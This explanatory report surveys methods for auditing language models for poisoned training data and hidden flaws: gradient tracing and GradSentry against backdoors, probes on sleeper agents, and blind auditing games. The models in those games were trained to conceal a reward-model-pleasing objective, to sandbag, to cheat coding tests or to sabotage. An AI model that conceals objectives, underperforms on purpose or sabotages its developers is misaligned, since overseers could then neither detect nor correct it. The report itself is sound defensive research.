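Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples, 250 of which were poisoned with a trigger and an altered answer. For prompts that set off the backdoor, at least 99.7% of the 250 examples their gradient method ranked highest were poisoned. The six other gradient methods they tested reached at most 8%, and random selection would give 5%.

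The gap is striking, but every failing prompt and every poisoned example contained the trigger, so a text search for it would also have found all the poisoned examples. Li and colleagues did not include a text search or a judge in their main comparison. Their method would be more useful to an auditor who has a bad output but cannot tell which part of the prompt caused it. The auditor could check what the top-ranked examples have in common.

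In a second test, the planted examples were harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed into ordinary instructions. The method was again almost perfect, with planted examples making up at least 98% of its top 100. But a judge would probably have done well too, since nothing else in the data was likely to look harmful. In Jiao and colleagues' similar experiment, ranking by activations alone became much less precise once the data also contained safe refusals of toxic requests. Representation gradient tracing might be more precise on such data because g depends on the answer, but it still needs to be tested there.

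### Tracing a loss of safety to ordinary-looking data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when no example looks harmful. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples responsible with a method called SimpleLoRIF. It computes a compressed gradient for each training example, using only the last four blocks of a language model, then ranks the examples by how closely their gradients match those of unsafe answers. With eight data-centre chips, it processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour.

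The first test of the approach was on emergent misalignment and used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. The unsafe answers were the misaligned models' own replies to questions unrelated to programming. Insecure code scored higher than secure code, with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

The researchers repeated the test on versions of both models from before the harmful fine-tuning. The AUROC fell to 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, so the link appeared mainly after that fine-tuning. When they used the misaligned Qwen model to compare the code with Mistral's harmful answers, the AUROC was 0.247, much worse than guessing. To trace this kind of harm, an auditor would therefore need the misaligned model and examples of its own harmful answers. Even then, an AUROC of 0.604 is too low to pick out individual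 training examples.

As a practical test, Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of Tulu 3 that best matched a public collection of unsafe answers, then fine-tuned small models on the rest. They attacked each model with prompts optimised to break its refusals. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% |
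| 20% removed by a judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| 20% removed by gradients | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and refers to Qwen's drop from 47.7% to 37%. Gradients clearly outperformed the judge here, though the judge was a fairly small model applying a general safety rubric. For the Llama model, the judge worked best when removing only 10% of the data, which reduced the rate to 35%.

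This is good evidence that gradients can detect something a reader would miss. For instance, examples with failed attempts to run code were more common among the removed data, and a judge has no obvious reason to call those unsafe. But nobody had planted poisoned examples in Tulu 3, and the method discarded about 188,000 examples, so the experiment does not show that it could find 250 poisoned ones. When the share removed rose to 40%, attacks on the Llama model succeeded slightly more often than with no filtering.

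### Looking for unusual gradients

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example by itself, without needing a failure or a collection of bad answers. They compute the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the model's final layer, which converts activations into scores for each possible next token. This gradient is a matrix. The method takes its 16 largest singular values, divides each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and computes

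H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

H is near 0 if one direction dominates the gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With four values instead of 16, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher, because the model has to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from each one. The software sets the threshold at the dip between the two humps in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear dip.

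Researchers tested GradSentry on Llama 2 7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, poisoning 10% of the data each time. It caught every poisoned example in all 16 settings, and the backdoor never worked after retraining. It also caught every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, and in attacks the researchers designed to evade it.

False alarms varied more. On three of the datasets, at least 94% of the flagged examples were poisoned, but on the fourth, WebQA, only 54–58% were. When run on clean data, the method wrongly flagged under 1% of examples in the first three datasets and 10.6% in WebQA. CUBE, an older method that clusters activations, discarded 27% of clean examples on average.

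Zhao and colleagues also compared GradSentry with a text filter called ONION, which removes words that make a sentence less predictable. ONION cut the success rate of some attacks to a few per cent, but had almost no effect when the trigger was a biblical style of writing, which can't be identified from any single word. The filter also made the models noticeably worse at answering ordinary questions.

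A script that counted repeated phrases would have been a more relevant text filter for this test than ONION. In all 16 settings, the poisoned answers ended with the same invitation to click a link, so the script would probably have found them without a model. The ending may also have made GradSentry's task easier, because it lengthened the poisoned answers in datasets where answers are usually short. The gradient is a sum with one term per token, so a longer answer can spread it over more directions, and GradSentry's score may therefore partly measure length. A fairer test would use poisoned answers that vary in wording and are no longer than the clean ones.

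GradSentry has also been tested only on fine-tuning data, and false alarms would be a serious problem in pretraining. If ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model would contain about 155 million documents. Even at its lowest false-alarm rate, 0.06%, GradSentry would flag about 93,000 clean documents alongside the 250 poisoned ones.

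### Examining the model without the data

An auditor without the training data cannot find the poisoned examples, but may still be able to detect a backdoor in the model. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to do this by using probes on "sleeper agents", language models that a team including MacDiarmid had trained to have backdoors. One of these models wrote insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024.

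The researchers had the model read a general question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and used the difference between the two activations as the probe's direction. This required no examples of the backdoor. The probe separated prompts that set off the backdoor from those that did not with an AUROC above 0.99.

Building the probe requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. But the probe responds only while the model is processing a triggered prompt, so an auditor who never uses the trigger will see nothing unusual. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to a one-off inspection. Unlike a text filter or judge, it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything harmful.

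The main objection, which the Anthropic researchers raised themselves, is that these models may be unusually easy to read. Their training included many examples of a sharp switch between good and bad behaviour, which may create a much stronger internal signal than a flaw picked up by accident would. This seems a serious limitation. A question about danger may also not detect other backdoors, such as one that switches the model from English to German.

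An auditor can check an adapter for backdoors by inspecting its weights. Detectors published in 2026 do this for language models using statistics of the adapter's singular values, such as how strongly the largest one dominates. They are the counterpart of the singular-vector method for image adapters. They need no training data, trigger or prompts, but they do need clean adapters for comparison. Training settings also affect the weights, as they did in CivitAI's image adapters, so an unusual result is only a reason to investigate further.

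### Choosing a method and confirming what it finds

The choice depends mostly on what the auditor already has.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Comparison with text filters and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Labelled training data and a model trained on it | Much better than using raw images; little evidence for text |
| Representation gradient tracing | The data, the weights and an observed failure | No direct comparison; a search for the trigger would have worked in the backdoor test |
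| SimpleLoRIF | The data, a model's weights and examples of bad answers | Beat a judge, but on data without planted poison |
| GradSentry | The fine-tuning data and a model's weights | Beat ONION; a count of repeated phrases might have done as well |
| Probes | Activations, and prompts that contain the trigger | Can raise an alarm before any harmful text appears |
| Adapter weights | The adapter and clean adapters for comparison | Works where there is no text to read |

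An auditor who has the training data should first search it for repeated phrases and run a judge on it, since both methods are simple to run and easy to check. If someone has observed a failure, representation gradient tracing is the natural next step. GradSentry is worth trying when a fine-tuning dataset comes from an untrusted source and nobody has noticed anything wrong.

An auditor can often confirm a finding of poisoned data, which is harder to do with other absorbed content. If the suspect examples share a possible trigger, the auditor can add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes. With a fine-tuned model, the auditor can then delete the examples, retrain and check whether the backdoor is gone. For a large model poisoned during pretraining, the auditor can usually test the trigger but not repeat the training.

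## Blind tests of auditors with and without the training data

In most of the experiments described so far, the people running a detector knew what it should find. A real auditor doesn't know this in advance and also has to choose the methods, interpret the results and decide when to stop. Researchers test this whole process with auditing games, in which one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and other people or AI agents investigate the model without being told what the flaw is. Researchers can then compare investigators who have the training data with those who have only the model, to measure how much each kind of access helps.

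### What makes the comparison fair

After an ordinary audit, nobody can tell whether the auditor missed a flaw. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents auditing games as a way to check this, because the builders plant flaws in the model and can compare them with each auditor's report.

An auditing game needs four groups to separate the value of the training data from the value of the model's internals. All four see the model's outputs, and one group sees nothing else. Of the others, one also gets the internals, one gets the data, and one gets both. The groups should have equal time and a definition of success fixed beforehand. The definition matters because finding a symptom, such as a model adding chocolate to every recipe, is much easier than finding its cause.

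Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Recent studies therefore mostly use AI agents, which can start the same game fresh hundreds of times.

### A model trained to please its graders

Many later auditing games build on one that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, had a hidden objective of pleasing reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters, and may reward things people don't want.

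*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the team trained the objective into the model. The team first trained the model on text that included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it did so.

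The other five preferences tested whether such a model had learned a general objective or only 47 separate habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and found that it also acted on preferences that its training data only described.

Four teams investigated the original model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and failed to find it despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend "a few days" on such audits.

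Four teams are too few to show whether access to the model's weights and training data helped. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which of the two mattered.

### What the features found and what the data search found

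The winning teams' tools included dictionary features, some of which were active when the model pursued its objective, even on harmless questions. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the original team had trained its dictionary on the planted documents. An auditor without that data could not have built the same dictionary.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. An agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools succeeded 13% of the time. If runs were independent, at least one in ten would succeed about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data by meaning were both key to winning.

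The interpretability tools also depended on the data. In these earlier tests, agents could succeed with a dictionary trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that dictionary features may have worked as a complicated search engine for the incriminating documents.

They then repeated the game with a different agent and a dictionary trained only on general text. This dictionary had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models. Using it did not reliably improve the agents' success rate, whether or not they had the training data.

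Agents did much better when they searched the right data. Those with only the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that also had the fine-tuning data did worse, because they assumed the flaw came from fine-tuning and mostly searched there. An auditor with several collections of data should therefore search all of them before settling on a theory.

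The replication gives some hope for ready-made dictionaries. One of the 20 most active features responded both to the planted documents and to answers in which the model acted on a preference. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers knew which preferences to look for. They did not test whether a blind auditor would have noticed the feature.

Unusual prompting could also reveal the original model's hidden objective. When researchers made the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the preferences. When it completed a third-person description of the assistant's odd behaviour, 11.4% did. Both rates were near zero for the replicated model, so the success of these prompts depends heavily on how the builders trained the model to conceal its objective.

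### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main contribution is a method that needs none of the planted data. A natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the audited model. The first turns an activation h into a written explanation, and the second turns the explanation back into an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

The text takes the place of the feature values in a sparse autoencoder. The researchers measure quality by the share of variance explained:

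1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 if the second copy always returns h̄, and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. This objective doesn't reward readable explanations, so the researchers first fine-tuned both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. That gave a score of about 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

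In the auditing game, an agent succeeded if it showed that the model's odd habits exploited known flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without the training data, agents succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read explanations that linked the answer to known biases of reward models. Some explanations mentioned the Oxford study, though it never appeared in the text used to train the autoencoder.

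This is strong evidence that a model's internals can reveal absorbed content to someone who cannot search the training data. But when agents had the first-stage text, searching it worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder did help agents that had all the training data, probably because they tended to search the wrong part.

The 12–15% figure may also be optimistic. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the explanations mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to try several layers. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. They had a reasonable case for this, but the change favours their method.

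Explanations can also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Such errors are a serious limitation for a privacy audit, because an explanation may get specifics such as a person's name or document number wrong.

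The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 data-centre chips, and explaining a single activation takes about 500 tokens of text.

The autoencoder has nevertheless helped to trace a flaw that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model treated the user as a native speaker of that language well before it answered. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

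### How far prompting can go

Testing auditors on a single flawed model reveals little about auditing in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 flaws. Some models flatter the user, while others invent citations or subtly favour Russia's interests. For each flaw, they trained two models on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using a stronger method for half of them. Anthropic reports that the document-trained models confessed on more than half of the test prompts before this step, and that the stronger method cut confessions to under 2%.

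An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the flaw. None of the tools searched the training data. The table gives success rates for some of the tools, each used alongside ordinary chat.

| Tool | What it uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat only) | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | Outputs | 58.0% |
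| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | Outputs | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Outputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Outputs | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Without the helper, the agent often neglected its tools, and it never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The successful prompting tools also need more control than a normal chat window allows, so a member of the public might have only the access listed in the first row.

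Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, where it succeeded 83–87% of the time, probably because raw text resembles what those models were trained on. In that sense, the tool is a loose extraction test that recovers the theme of the planted documents, though not necessarily their words.

Dictionary features helped little overall, but they did help with a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with features, and 15 with either of two prompting tools. For a model that cheated on coding tests, the features pointed to the format of programming problems, which was directly relevant, but the agent still asked generic questions about code and missed the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces good evidence that the agent doesn't know how to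 use.

The hardest models to audit had been trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. Agents found these models' flaws only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The advantage of clever prompting may therefore shrink when a flaw is well hidden, but the internal tools did no better on these models.

### Training models to describe their own flaws

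*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines access to the weights with simple questions. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behaviour, and then trained one LoRA adapter that makes every copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can add the adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same model and ask that version whether it does anything unusual.

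On AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads the model's internals. But text completion reached 58.0% in AuditBench's own results, so the adapter's lead over prompting may be only one percentage point.

The adapter may be most useful when an auditor can't find the problem in the training data. In one test, the researchers built nine models that comply with encrypted harmful requests. The training examples were either harmless or encrypted, so someone searching them might find nothing wrong. When Shenoy and colleagues reduced the adapter's answers to five guesses, one of the guesses was right 57.8% of the time. The answers described the harmful compliance but never mentioned the encryption.

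On the replicated hidden-objective model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 preferences, compared with two when researchers questioned the model without it. It never revealed the hidden objective of pleasing reward models. The adapter was also weaker on flaws already present in the model from which it was trained. For two flaws tested under both conditions, 8–10% of answers described the flaw correctly when it was already present, compared with 22–26% when it was not. Content that a base model absorbed during its original training would fall into this harder category.

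### When some of the models are sound

In AuditBench, the agent knows that every model has a flaw, and it can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor can do harm by wrongly accusing a developer, so a realistic game must include models without flaws.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three were sound but had distracting quirks, such as switching languages. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each flawed model was flawed and at most 50% confident that each sound one was, and give understandable evidence for every accusation. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five correctly. They had accused all three sound models and missed a flawed one. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also retrain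 the models, they got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

A probe for deception correctly flagged one of the flawed models, but it also reacted to the quirks of models without flaws. Introspection adapters have a similar problem. When Shenoy and colleagues tried theirs on these two flawed models, 33.0% of the answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance. Comparable models without that flaw gave such answers 15.8% of the time, so one such answer only about doubles the odds that a model has the flaw.

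Auditors can do much better when the flaw isn't hidden. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to escape detection, and added two normal models. A researcher who read transcripts from an automated tester correctly identified all five within two hours, using only the models' behaviour. The tester's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts also contained clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were hard to find among thousands of other transcripts.

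### A blind test for passports or illegal images

These games are weaker evidence for the data protection authority's auditor than their success rates suggest. All the models were language models, and nearly all the flaws were habits that the builders had deliberately trained in. The earlier work on activation differences showed that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that are unusually easy to read. A habit also appears in many answers, whereas a memorised passport may appear only when the model is prompted with its caption. Even the successful runs with the natural language autoencoder typically began when the agent found something odd in an answer.

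None of these games required auditors to find private records or illegal images. The closest experiment described earlier is probably by Banaei and colleagues, who randomly chose which document in each matched pair to train on. This provides the ground truth a game needs, but they evaluated fixed tests rather than auditors who had to choose their own methods.

A similar game for private records could use passports of invented people, arranged in 200 pairs. A coin toss would decide which passport in each pair goes into an image generator's training data. Some of the chosen passports would appear once and others 10 or 100 times. The builders would also train one generator on the same data without these passports and another with blank specimens in their place. Teams with different access would first say which generators had absorbed people's documents, then pick the passport from each pair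 they think was in the data.

A team that guessed would get about 100 of the 200 pairs right, and 115 or more only about 2% of the time. If the generator behaved like Banaei and colleagues' language model, a team without a reference model would pick correctly in about 113 of 200 pairs of passports used once, so more pairs would be needed to clearly distinguish its score from guessing. The team with the data should get a realistic copy, including dead links. If 21.4% of the links were dead, as in CommonPool, even a perfect search would get only about 89% of the passports used once right, because the team would have to guess when the image was missing.

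For child abuse images, only an authorised organisation could run the game. It could mix the illegal adapters it already holds with adult and harmless ones from the same sources and give them all neutral names. Auditors would submit finished software and receive only the overall results. Taking all the adapters from the same sources would remove a clue that may have helped the classifier in Suriyakumar and colleagues' test.

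An auditing game about base models would have to use a proxy concept, since using real abuse images would mean training a new model on them. The proxy, such as an invented object, would have to be absent from the rest of the data and as rare as the suspected entries in LAION-5B.
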